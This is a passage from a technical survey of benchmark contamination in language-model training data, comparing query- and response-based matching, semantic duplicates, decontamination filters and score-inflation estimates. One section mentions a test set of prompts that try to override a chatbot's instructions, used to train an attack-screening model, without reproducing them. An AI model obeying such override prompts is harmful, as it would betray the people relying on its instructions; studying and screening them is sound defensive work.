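The lack of a response match is often much weaker evidence against a leak than a long match is for one. Suppose a developer had a model write new solutions for an SFT dataset, so that only one in ten leaked questions still has its original program. Finding the original program would still multiply the odds of a leak by about 100,000. Not finding it would multiply them by only about 0.9, because most leaked questions no longer have it.

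### Long replies in one embedding

Long replies also cause false positives because they tend to dominate a joint embedding. If a model averages the vectors of all tokens, as the 1C model does, a 30-word question before a 570-word reply supplies only about 5% of the vectors. A match based only on the replies' shared style is a false positive by presence, and also by effect unless the solutions teach the same method.

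For MBPP, Spiesberger and colleagues embedded the task and the solution separately when they searched pre-training text, but joined them when they searched instruction data, where each record holds a prompt and a reply. Joining makes the formats comparable, but the longer part can still dominate the comparison, so a judge still has to check the matches.

### Leaks that a response condition rejects

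A rule that requires the response to match produces false negatives in several situations.

**The answer is absent.** This is true of 11% to 30% of the items that *Infini-gram mini* flagged. Leaving them in the data is an error if contamination is defined by the presence of test items, but probably not if it is defined by their effect, as long as the text is used only for ordinary pre-training.

**The text gives the answer in another form.** One test question asks which of four animals a hawk is most likely to swoop down on, and the correct option is C, a gecko. A research paper in The Pile completes the sentence with "a gecko" but never mentions option C. A search for the letter would miss the answer, just as a search for "0.5" would miss "1/2". Such misses are false negatives by both standards, because a model could learn the correct answer from the text. They made up 2% to 6% of the flagged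 items.

**The answer is wrong.** A page may contain a test question followed only by wrong answers, as in decon's lens example. Clearing the page is a mistake if contamination means that the question appears in the training data, but correct if it means that training on the page inflates the score. Even then, the item is still compromised as a measure of what the model can do, because learning a wrong answer could lower the score.

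**The answer is in another document.** An exam board might publish the questions in one file and the answer key in another. A rule that requires the question and answer to be in the same document misses this unpaired leak. The miss is a false negative by presence. It may also be one by effect, since unpaired leaks slightly raised translation scores in one of the experiments described above. Pooling matches from the whole corpus would catch the leak, but would also combine unrelated matches, as may have happened with the 11 items in the 1C audit.

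An RL prompt can copy a test question word for word but come with no response, so query-response similarity can't be measured. Leaving the prompt in the data is a false negative by both standards, because reinforcement learning on test questions without answers has improved performance.

A rule can avoid many of these errors by counting a matching response as support for a flag and keeping the flag when no response matches. Ettinger and colleagues similarly describe the answer as supporting evidence that is particularly important when the question contains little information or has been edited. When a long question matches word for word, the response adds little evidence that the question is in the data, but it still helps estimate whether the leak could have raised a score.

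### A few leaks among millions of documents

Real leaks are rare, so even a small false positive rate can produce more wrong flags than correct ones. Suppose a developer checks 10 million documents, 100 of which contain a test question. If the query-only check flags all 100 but also flags 0.1% of the other documents, or about 10,000, then only about 1% of its flags are correct.

The table shows three versions of a rule that adds a condition on the response. The example assumes that 80 of the 100 leaked documents also include the reference answer, roughly in line with the web searches described above. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of leaks that the rule finds. Both measures count a document as a leak if it contains the question, with or without the answer.

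| Rule | Leaks found | False positives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 100% |
| Query and a letter that matches by chance 1 time in 4 | 85 | 2,500 | 3% | 85% |
| Query and a long response that matches by chance 1 time in 1,000 | 80 | 10 | 89% | 80% |
| The same long response, but only 10 leaked documents still have it | 10 | 10 | 50% | 10% |

Matching on both the question and the answer letter finds 85 leaks. These are the 80 documents that contain the answer and 5 of the 20 that don't, which match by chance. Adding the letter removes three quarters of the false positives, but precision is still only 3%. Matching on a long response instead of the letter removes almost all the false positives but misses the 20 documents that contain only the question.

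The third row looks even better if leaks are judged by their effect on scores. If the documents are for pre-training and only the 80 with answers can raise scores, the rule finds every leak that matters. The last row represents SFT data in which a model has rewritten most of the solutions. All 100 prompts may come with a correct answer, so recall is only 10% by both standards.

*LessLeak-Bench* (2025) compared 83 software-engineering benchmarks with the Python, Java and C/C++ files in the training data of the code model StarCoder, about 1.7 trillion pairs. Software flagged each pair whose two-token runs had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.7. Eight annotators with programming experience then reviewed the flagged pairs. Two checked each pair independently, and a third settled disagreements.

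Of the 6,691 pairs the software flagged, 1,950 were real duplicates and 4,741 (71%) were false positives by presence. The software wrongly flagged only about three of every billion pairs it compared, but at that rate, a test item compared with 20 million Java files would have about a 6% chance of at least one false match.

The errors were very unevenly distributed:

| Benchmark | Pairs flagged | Real duplicates |
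|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs (program repair) | 84 | 84 |
| BigCloneBench (finding duplicate code) | 667 | 513 |
| SWE-Bench (fixing issues in software projects) | 2,175 | 221 |
| CodeReview, Java version | 1,330 | 0 |

SWE-Bench and the Java version of CodeReview account for 69% of the false positives. Precision averaged across the benchmarks would misrepresent both, as well as QuixBugs, where every flag was correct. The difference may arise because two-token runs are very short and much unrelated code shares them, though the researchers do not explain it this way. These results also show that comparing code does not guarantee precision. A match on a long program is strong evidence only if the measure compares enough of the program's distinctive parts.

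How much precision matters depends on the purpose. A developer who cleans 10 million training documents can usually remove 10,000 of them by mistake without much harm, although most of those may be useful material, such as mathematics problems. But if a researcher wants to estimate how much of a benchmark has leaked, the same 10,000 false positives would make the estimate useless without a second check.

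### Errors by item format

The best measure also depends on the format of the test item. For writing prompts, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* uses the shared-detail rule described earlier. It avoids measuring the share of single words in common, which can flag long prompts because of generic academic expressions.

The table below applies to text that people wrote and published, such as web pages. In SFT and RL data, a clear match on the query should be enough in every format, because the original response is often missing or replaced. The table's preferences are inferences from the errors described above, because the studies tested different measures on different data.

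| Item format | Measure to prefer | Main remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Query-only, with the options included | Flags pages that don't mark the correct option: a false positive by effect |
| Short answer | Query-only, with a judge for near matches | Flags the same problem with different numbers: a false positive by presence, but sometimes correct by effect |
| Code | Separate searches for the task and the program, with little weight on common code | Flags unrelated programs that share boilerplate: a false positive by both standards |
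| Translation | Query-response, with the source and the reference in the same document | Misses a source sentence next to a different correct translation: a false negative by presence of the query, and possibly by effect |
| Open-ended chat | Query-only, with a shared title, name or other specific detail | Misses a grading rubric that leaked without the prompt: a possible false negative by effect |

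## Can either measure find a test problem that has been reworded or reinvented?

Measures based on wording miss almost all reworded and reinvented problems, whether they compare the question, the solution or both. Embeddings find many more, but they also return problems that only seem similar, so a person or a language model has to check the results. A reworded problem is a test question that someone has rewritten without changing its meaning. A reinvented problem has the same solution as a test question, but its writer may never have seen the test. Both are semantic duplicates if learning the training text is enough to solve the test item.

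### Rewriting a test until it passes the filter

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a strong language model such as GPT-4 reword each test question. They ran a contamination check on the new version and asked for another if the check still found a match. One GSM8K question begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day". In the reworded version the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day", and a search for shared 10-grams finds no match.

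They then fine-tuned small models on the rewritten tests and scored them on the originals.

| Test | Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 45.3 | 82.0 |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 14.6 | 86.7 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 7B | 32.9 | 67.7 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

GPT-4, then the strongest model available, scored 67.0 on HumanEval.

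The training was far heavier than an accidental leak would be. The MMLU models, for example, went through the rewritten questions 16 times. The rewriting procedure also kept only versions that the filter missed. The experiment therefore showed that an undetected copy can raise scores a great deal, but not how often real copies go undetected.

The researchers made two reworded versions of MMLU, one with only the questions rewritten and one with the answer options rewritten too (the version in the table). The 13B model scored 89.9 on the first and 85.9 on the second. With Chinese translations instead of English rewording, the scores were 93.7 and 80.9. The models seem to have gained more when the correct option kept its exact wording.

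Unchanged answer options make a reworded copy easier to find, but different questions that share the same options can produce false matches. Two different MMLU questions about group theory both offer "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True", in that order, so an n-gram check can match them on the options alone.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues proposed the search that NVIDIA and others now use, in which embeddings select possible matches and a language model judges them. Using this search, they found that two pre-training datasets, RedPajama and StarCoder-Data, overlapped with 8% to 18% of HumanEval. They also found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval in CodeAlpaca, a set of exercises that GPT-3.5 wrote. Generating training data with a model can therefore introduce test problems by accident.

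### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues applied the same idea to far more text. They embedded about 260 GB of Olmo 3's training data, consisting of a 1% sample of the pre-training text and all of the data for three later stages: SFT, preference training (prompts with a better and a worse reply) and RL. They searched it for items from four tests:

- MBPP, a set of short Python tasks
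- CodeForces, a set of competitive-programming problems
- ZebraLogic, the logic puzzles mentioned earlier
- MuSR, from which they used long murder mysteries that the model has to solve

Their definition of a duplicate is broad. It includes training problems that ask for more than the test item but whose solutions also solve it, and training problems that supply the key insight needed to solve it.

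They embedded MBPP's tasks and solutions separately for comparison with pre-training text, and together for comparison with instruction data. For each test item, they took candidates from the 0.1% of training texts with the highest cosine similarity to it, usually 100 from each of the five datasets. Gemini 3 Flash judged each pair of test item and candidate, and Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs it flagged. For MBPP, they told Gemini 3 Flash to ignore any solutions and compare only the tasks. A solution could therefore help to find a candidate, but was not supposed to affect Flash's verdict.

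The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to test the judge. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. When the test problem was a special case of the training problem, it missed 30.4% of the pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of any category of non-duplicates.

They found at least one semantic duplicate for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem. The MBPP figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because a small error rate matters when a single flag is enough. The judge flagged 4.5% of the MBPP pairs that the researchers had labelled unrelated. If it made independent errors at that rate on 100 unrelated texts, the chance of at least one flag would be

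1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The second check should remove many of these errors. Counting only each problem's closest match is also more robust to them. By that count, about 90% of MBPP problems still had a duplicate, compared with 28% of CodeForces problems, so most MBPP problems probably do have one. The judge flagged none of the unrelated CodeForces pairs in the validation, so these errors are much less of a concern for CodeForces.

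### What the filters removed

The researchers then ran published decontamination methods on the duplicates they had found. The table gives the share that each would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's rule: a shared run of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's rule: a shared 13-gram | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
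| Tools for finding copied code | Not run | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings, cosine of at least 0.8 | Not run | 0.20% |
| All methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The filters would probably catch somewhat larger shares of the duplicates in raw data. Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the training data, which may have removed some of the easiest copies before the search began. Still, even a filter that caught ten times as many of the MBPP duplicates would miss about 94% of them.

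The two code methods are the closest thing here to a test of response similarity, and they did little better than the n-gram rules. Comparing the code of solutions could not replace comparing the meaning of the problems.

Reflection and *K2-Horizon* both acknowledge that paraphrases can escape their filters. In Spiesberger and colleagues' survey of nine model releases from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, only the Gemini 2.5 report mentioned a semantic check, and it didn't describe the method.

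### Close embeddings that are not duplicates

No threshold on embedding similarity to a test item separates duplicates from other training texts. Fewer than 1% of the sampled pairs with a cosine similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8. A filter that removed every training text above 0.8 would therefore remove many texts that are not duplicates and leave many duplicates in the data.

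In ZebraLogic, most of the close matches that weren't real copies were logic puzzles of the same type but far simpler than the test's own. An embedding captures the type of puzzle rather than the particular clues needed to solve it.

A small specialised model might do better. The researchers fine-tuned two open models to imitate the judge's verdicts. On validation sets, the MBPP model found 89% of the duplicates and the CodeForces model found 84%, and about 97% of their flags were correct. But a quarter of the pairs in those sets were duplicates. Real data contain far fewer, so a much smaller share of the flags would be correct. Such a model could replace the expensive judge at the end of a search, but it would still need embeddings or something similar to select the pairs.

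### Mostly reinvented, not reworded

Few of the duplicates turned out to be simple rewordings. A language model sorted 2,350 of them by type:

| Type of duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| In another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| In another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| The complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
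| A more general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| A different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The last row is the largest for both tests, and the definition is most open to dispute there. One MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any part of a binary string. Its supposed duplicate is to find the largest sum of any consecutive run in a list of numbers. A programmer who knows the second problem can solve the first by counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, but noticing this could be the difficult part of the task. On a strict reading of the definition, learning only the second problem might not be "enough to solve the test item".

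Other matches are clear duplicates but so ordinary that it is hard to call them leaks. One MBPP task is to compute the volume of a sphere, and the search found a C++ function that does this. A programmer could have written that function without seeing MBPP. Under the presence standard, the match is the same task but not a copy of the test item. The function's origin is irrelevant under the effect standard, because a model can learn the formula from the code either way.

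### Exact copies of ZebraLogic

The search also found the word-for-word copies of ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's RL data, which were concentrated among the harder puzzles. At least 70% of puzzles with a grid of 4 × 4 or larger had an exact copy.

N-gram matching works best on such copies, so the similarity measure was probably not at fault. Spiesberger and colleagues do not explain how the copies got past the filter. The filter may never have compared this test with that dataset. Even the most accurate measure cannot find copies if a developer leaves the benchmark or the training set out of the comparison.

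Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score was 18% after SFT, 28.4% after preference training and 32.9% after RL. The researchers found no copies of the test in the preference data and think the increase during RL likely came from training directly on the test. That is plausible, but the scores alone don't show it, because preference training raised the score by more than twice as much.

### Training on duplicates

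To measure the effect of duplicates, the researchers split each test in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, the "seen" items. They generated the semantic duplicates themselves and had Claude Opus 4.5 write worked answers. Then they tested the model on the original items from both halves and on a related test: TrueDetective for MuSR, the science questions of ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP. The table shows accuracy in percent.

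| Test | Training data added | Seen half | Unseen half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | New stories with altered details | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| MuSR | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
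| ZebraLogic | Paraphrased, with shuffled clues and new categories | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| ZebraLogic | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Reworded tasks with new solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, training on semantic duplicates raised scores by about 20 points, as much as training on exact copies did. Scores rose just as much on the half of the mysteries whose duplicates the model had not seen, so seeing a duplicate of a mystery gave it no visible advantage on that mystery. Spiesberger and colleagues call this kind of improvement *shallow generalization*, meaning that gains extend to other items of the same test but not to related tests.

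The evidence that the gains stop there is weak. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective before and after the training, so that test may have been too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles.

The similar texts barely changed MuSR or MBPP scores and lowered those on ZebraLogic. The researchers conclude that topical similarity does not explain the gains. For MuSR, however, the closest texts in the corpus had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, and none resembled a MuSR mystery. The result therefore rules out an effect from loosely related text, but not from practice on other mysteries in the same style. The improvement on the unseen half suggests that such practice produced the gains. The quality of the worked answers also mattered, since the models scored about 82% with GPT-4.1 mini as the teacher, compared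 with 86% with Claude Opus 4.5.

ZebraLogic is an exception, because semantic duplicates hardly helped and the most heavily altered ones lowered the score by almost nine points. The researchers suspect that the combined changes moved the puzzles and their worked answers too far from the test. Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half the puzzles, so calling them "unseen" is not quite accurate.

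HumanEval is the other exception. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, while training on exact copies lowered it by 6. An earlier version of the paper, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), suggests that the varied duplicates made the model generalise. This fits the MBPP scores, where exact copies helped mainly on the seen half and semantic duplicates helped on both. But the MBPP and HumanEval scores have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the 7-point gain on the unseen half of MBPP could easily be chance.

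### A more realistic dose

In those experiments the added training data consisted entirely of duplicates. The researchers therefore ran another set in which duplicates made up a small part of ordinary SFT data. For MBPP, about 40% of the texts in the top 0.1% by cosine similarity were duplicates, which gives a rate of

0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004

or 4 duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training examples. They applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 examples with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. The table shows how many points higher the models scored than models trained on the clean data, after ten passes.

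| Model | Semantic duplicates, seen half | Semantic duplicates, unseen half | Exact copies, unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | +16.9 | +11.4 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.2 | +9.9 | +6.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +15.3 | +11.4 | +11.7 |

All the gains from semantic duplicates were statistically significant, although Olmo's gain on the unseen half was only narrowly so (p = 0.037). Olmo had shown no gain on that half after five passes, and part of the later difference arose because the clean model got worse.

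The rate of duplicates used in training is more realistic for some tests than for others. It comes from MBPP, whose short tasks resemble many other programming exercises. Olmo 3's post-training data and the pre-training sample contained no duplicates of MuSR, and only a few of each CodeForces problem among the roughly 350 million texts searched. Murder mysteries also made up 5% of the training mix, a large share for one kind of puzzle. A gain of 10 to 11 points is therefore a reasonable estimate for a test of common tasks, but probably too high for a test of unusual ones.

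Item-by-item checks also can't remove the gains on unseen items. Even if a perfect check flagged every mystery with a duplicate in the training data, and an evaluator dropped those from the test, the score on the remaining mysteries would still be about 10 points higher than if the model had not trained on the duplicates. Whether that counts as inflation depends on whether the test is meant to measure skill at these mysteries or reasoning in general.

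### When the response helps

A response can expose a reworded question if the solution has kept its wording, as in document (e) of the tank example. But suppose someone also rewrites the solution as "One hour takes a fifteenth of the water, so the cistern is dry after 15 hours." The problem and its solution are still the same, but neither text shares five consecutive words with the original. The answer, 15, is unchanged, but it is far too common to search for. A rule will miss this document whether it requires both parts to match or only one. SFT data often look like this because one model may rewrite the prompts and another may write new replies.

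For a reinvented problem, the solution can be more useful than the question for finding a match. A question about how many days it takes to read a 90-page book at 6 pages a day has nothing to do with tanks, but its solution is still 90 ÷ 6 = 15. However, a match on such a short calculation proves as little as a match on a short answer.

Programs for the same task can look very different. MBPP's solution for reversing the vowels in a word is a short Python function that collects the vowels and puts them back in reverse order. The match in the pre-training data is a Java program that moves inwards from both ends of the word, swapping vowels as it goes. The two share hardly any text, and a tool that looks for copied structure would not find much either. Yang and colleagues point out that matching is also harder because real code often includes lines that never run, which change a program's text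 without changing what it does.

Reading the response can also correct a verdict based on the question alone. Another MBPP task is to sort a dictionary by value. The judge labelled it equivalent to a training example containing Python code and a Chinese comment that describes the same task. But MBPP's solution puts the largest value first, while the training example puts the smallest first, so a model that reproduced the example would give the reverse of the expected answer. The pair is a duplicate by the judge's definition because the wording describes the same task, but it is weaker evidence of an inflated score than a duplicate with a matching solution would be.

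### Normalising the task before comparing it

Since solutions vary so much, another approach is to ignore them and make the questions easier to compare. Di, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *TRACER*, did this for coding tests and fine-tuning data, in four steps:

1. A language model rewrites every task description in a standard format that lists the objective, the input, the output and the constraints.
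2. An embedding model compares the rewritten descriptions. Pairs with a similarity of 0.9 or more count as identical, and pairs at 0.6 or below count as unrelated.
3. A language model assigns the pairs in between to one of four categories.
4. A last check discards trivial tasks, such as adding up a list, because so many tutorials include them.

The four categories separate degrees of overlap that most checks treat alike:

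| Category | Test task | Training task |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally identical | Return the largest number in a list | Find the largest number in an array |
| Nearly identical | Return the largest number in a list | Return the largest number and its position |
| Shared logic | Return the longest string, breaking ties alphabetically | Print the longest string |
| Unrelated | Reverse a string | Find the shortest path in a graph |

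Two of the researchers labelled 540 pairs by hand, covering HumanEval, MBPP, LiveCodeBench and three fine-tuning datasets. With GPT-5 as the language model, TRACER assigned the categories with an F1 score of 0.91 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Without the first step, which rewrites the descriptions but adds no information, the score fell to 0.72. When thresholds on embedding similarity replaced the language model in the third step, the score was 0.37.

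The embeddings still reduced the number of pairs sent to GPT-5 from 171,654 to 13,489, which cut the estimated cost from $1,636 to $129 with no loss of accuracy.

Di and colleagues also compared TRACER with three older methods. For this test, they counted a pair as contaminated unless its category was "unrelated".

| Method | What it compares | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROOTS | Words in the descriptions | 0.57 | 0.58 |
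| Riddell and colleagues' method | Text and program similarity | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Yang and colleagues' method, with GPT-5 | Descriptions, using a judge | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| TRACER | Normalised descriptions, using a judge | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Program similarity found just over half of the contaminated pairs. The researchers attribute this to the many correct solutions a task can have.

Yang and colleagues' method has low recall partly because it looks for reworded copies, and 128 of the 265 contaminated pairs shared only their logic. A recall of 0.17 corresponds to about 45 pairs. Even if all of these were among the other 137 pairs, whose tasks were identical or nearly so, the method would have found only about a third of that group.

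TRACER's recall was also measured only on labelled pairs with an embedding similarity above 0.5, so the test included no duplicates that the embeddings had placed further apart. Because TRACER does not use solutions, it can miss overlap that appears only in the programs. About half of its 59 errors with GPT-5 came from failing to identify the idea two tasks shared.

TRACER's last step discards trivial tasks, which removed 18.6% of the pairs it would otherwise have reported. This makes its contamination figures hard to compare with those for Olmo 3, because the same step would probably remove many of the MBPP duplicates in Olmo 3's data, such as the one for a sphere's volume. Discarding trivial tasks makes sense for finding leaks, since a match on a beginner's exercise is poor evidence that anyone copied a test. But it may discard relevant examples if the aim is to find everything that could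 raise a score.

### Translated tests

Translation removes almost all shared wording. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, saw this when they checked the training data of a small model that screens messages for attacks on chatbots. One of their tests has 4,417 prompts that try to override a chatbot's instructions, in a Russian and an English version. In an n-gram scan, at least 27.1% of the Russian version overlapped with the training data, including 200 substantial prompts that matched word for word. The overlap for the English version was 0.07%, or about three prompts.

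The Russian prompts overlap with the training data because their source was also a source of training data. The English test could still be contaminated despite its figure, as Oblakov and colleagues point out. Their scan compares words within one language, so it cannot match an English prompt with its Russian translation.

Adding the response would not help here, because every prompt in the test is an attack and the correct response is always the label "unsafe". In mathematics or programming, however, formulas and code can stay the same in translation, so a search for them might still find the item.

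The model caught 99.9% of the Russian attacks and 88% of the English ones. The overlap may explain part of the difference, but the model's training also emphasised Russian, and there is no version trained without the overlapping prompts to compare it with.

There is better evidence that training on translated test problems can raise scores. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on MMLU questions and options translated into Chinese, its score on the English original rose from 54.8 to 80.9. CodeLlama 13B's score on HumanEval rose less, from 36.0 to 48.2, after training on versions in C, but it reached 67.1 after training on versions in five languages.

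Finding translated copies requires an embedding model trained on both languages, or translating either the test problem or the training text first. A judge that reads both languages can then confirm the match. The search of Olmo 3's training data found a few duplicates this way, including the dictionary task with the Chinese comment, but they made up less than 2% of the total. The share may be low because most of the training data is in English, or because the embeddings match texts poorly across languages.

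## Do models score higher on the items that a check flags?

Models score higher on flagged items in some benchmarks but not in others, and the size of the gap depends heavily on how the check is set up. To measure the gap, researchers split a benchmark into flagged items and the rest, called clean items, and compare the model's scores on the two groups. Even a large gap doesn't show that a leak caused it, because the flagged items may be easier. Researchers still rely on this comparison because it can be run on a model that is already trained.

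### Estimated performance gain

Singh and colleagues summarise the comparison as the estimated performance gain (EPG):

EPG = score on all items − score on clean items

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had already used this measure under another name. If a check flags a share f of the items, and the model scores a_F on these and a_C on the clean ones, then

EPG = f × (a_F − a_C)

A 30-point gap between flagged and unflagged items therefore adds 9 points to the overall score if the check flags 30% of the items, but only 0.3 points if it flags 1%.

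To judge whether a gain is more than noise, Singh and colleagues compute a z-score by dividing the gain by σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the item scores and N is the number of clean items. For each model and benchmark, they choose the threshold that gives the highest z-score. The formula treats the clean items as a separate sample, but they are part of the full set, so much of the random error cancels out. The correct standard error is √f times as large, where f is the fraction of items flagged. With 4% of the items flagged, the formula overstates the error fivefold and could easily hide a real gain. Choosing the threshold this way has the opposite effect, because the highest of many z-scores may be high by chance.

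### How the metric changes the answer

Singh and colleagues' method, ConTAM (Contamination Threshold Analysis Method), plots the EPG against the share of items flagged as the threshold falls. While the EPG rises, the model does well on the newly flagged items. A drop in the EPG means the check has started to flag items that give the model no advantage.

They applied ConTAM to four Llama 1 models (7 to 65 billion parameters) and three Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion) on 13 benchmarks, and compared four ways of scoring an item:

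- **N-gram match:** the item's n-gram overlap with the corpus.
- **Token match:** the share of its tokens that lie inside a matching n-gram.
- **Token extend:** the share of its tokens in matching stretches, which may continue past a few changed tokens.
- **Longest match:** the share of its tokens in the single longest matching stretch.

The table shows for how many of the seven models each metric gave a significant gain.

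| Benchmark | N-gram match | Token match | Token extend | Longest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a short text continues) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| HumanEval | 5 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| MMLU | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| MBPP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| MATH | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All 13 benchmarks (91 pairs of model and benchmark) | 37 | 36 | 33 | 54 |

The longest-match metric worked better overall than the metrics that pool an item's matches. Pooling adds up stock fragments of word problems, such as "to make every square inch of the", while a single long match is more likely to come from a copy of the problem. On HellaSwag, however, the pooled metrics gave a clearer signal at most thresholds.

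When Singh and colleagues shortened the n-grams from 10 tokens to 8 for PIQA, the share of items with any match rose from 33.8% to 67.9%, and the estimated gain of the largest Llama model also rose. On almost every benchmark, using n-grams longer than 8 tokens missed items that contributed to the gain, as did ignoring n-grams that occurred only once in the corpus. Allowing for changed tokens made almost no difference.

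The best thresholds were surprisingly low. For the Llama models, an MMLU item counted as contaminated once its longest match covered about 8% of its tokens, whereas Google's rule for PaLM requires 70% of the n-grams to match. One flagged GSM8K problem involves assembling 57 toy cars and 73 toy motorcycles. The closest training text has the same number of motorcycles but 84 cars, and the match covers 11.5% of the problem. The two larger Llama models solved it and the two smaller ones didn't. Singh and colleagues think the match is unlikely to be a false positive, but larger models solve more problems anyway, so their success here is weak evidence.

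With the best settings, the largest Llama model had an estimated gain of 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), 18 on HumanEval and at least 10 on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. Singh and colleagues conclude that many developers had underestimated the effect of contamination because they chose poor metrics. This is plausible, but the method selects the settings that produce the clearest gap. Singh and colleagues warn that a search through unsuitable metrics could select one that flags easy items, which is a real concern with a threshold of 8%.

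*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar analysis using an 8-gram check. For each dataset, Meta chose the threshold that gave the largest significant gain in score across three model sizes. PIQA and HellaSwag had many flagged items and a large estimated gain. The check also flagged 52% of Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, but the estimated gain was virtually zero. On SQuAD and MATH, low thresholds flagged many items without any gain. On some other benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the check flagged so many items that Meta could not get a good estimate of the gain.

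### When the flagged items are easier

Websites often copy questions about well-known facts and standard exercises, which a model may be able to answer without having seen the test. Suppose a check flags 300 of 1,000 items, and the developer also has an otherwise identical model trained without the test items. Both models score 60% on the 700 unflagged items.

| What happened | Model on flagged items | Twin on flagged items | Model on all items | Twin on all items | EPG | Actual inflation |
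|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flagged items are easier and the leak had no effect | 90% | 90% | 69% | 69% | 9 points | 0 points |
| The flagged items are typical and the leak helped | 90% | 60% | 69% | 60% | 9 points | 9 points |
| The flagged items are harder and the leak helped | 60% | 30% | 60% | 51% | 0 points | 9 points |

The EPG is 9 points whether the flagged items are easier or the leak raised the score. It is zero when the leak raised the score on hard items to the level of the others. The twin gives the right answer in each case, because its score on the flagged items, b_F, shows how difficult they are:

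inflation = f × (a_F − b_F)

When the flagged items are easier, this gives 0.3 × (90 − 90) = 0. If the only available model without the leak is stronger or weaker overall, a developer can compare the two gaps instead:

inflation = f × [(a_F − a_C) − (b_F − b_C)]

This version assumes that harder items lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which is unlikely if one model already answers almost everything correctly.

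The example also shows why a score on clean items alone can mislead. It is 60% in all three cases, but without the leak the model would have scored 69%, 60% or 51% on the full benchmark.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, tested corrections of this kind on two 8-billion-parameter Hubble models, one with planted test items in its training data and one without. They repeatedly drew tests of 500 items, 30% of them leaked, and tried to recover the score of the model without the leak. Giving less weight to items that the model had probably memorised worked well when the leaked items were a random selection. When the leaked items were the hardest, this weighting removed difficult questions from the test and left the score too high.

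The correction that worked under the widest range of conditions also estimates how the model would have done on the leaked items:

corrected score = average of [p × c + (1 − p) × y]

Here p is the estimated probability that the item leaked, c is the estimated probability that the model would have answered it correctly without the leak, and y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 otherwise. In the example with harder items, p is 1 for the 300 flagged items and c averages 0.3. The corrected score is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 60% = 51%, the same as the twin's.

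Developers rarely train a twin, so Wei and colleagues propose deliberately adding a few test items to the training data and using them to calibrate p. Ten items were enough for a simple predictor of p, but estimating c took far more data. The predictors of p did little better than chance on items that had leaked only once.

### What a gap of zero can mean

When a check flags many items but the EPG is zero, as with Natural Questions, the matching pages may contain the questions without the answers, or the model may be too weak to benefit from the leaked data. Singh and colleagues mention the second possibility for the Pythia models, which had many flagged items but no significant gain on GSM8K, MBPP and MATH.

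The detector may also be inaccurate. If its flags are unrelated to real leaks, the flagged and clean parts will contain the same share of leaked items, and the model will score about the same on both. Short, common phrases could cause such flags on Natural Questions.

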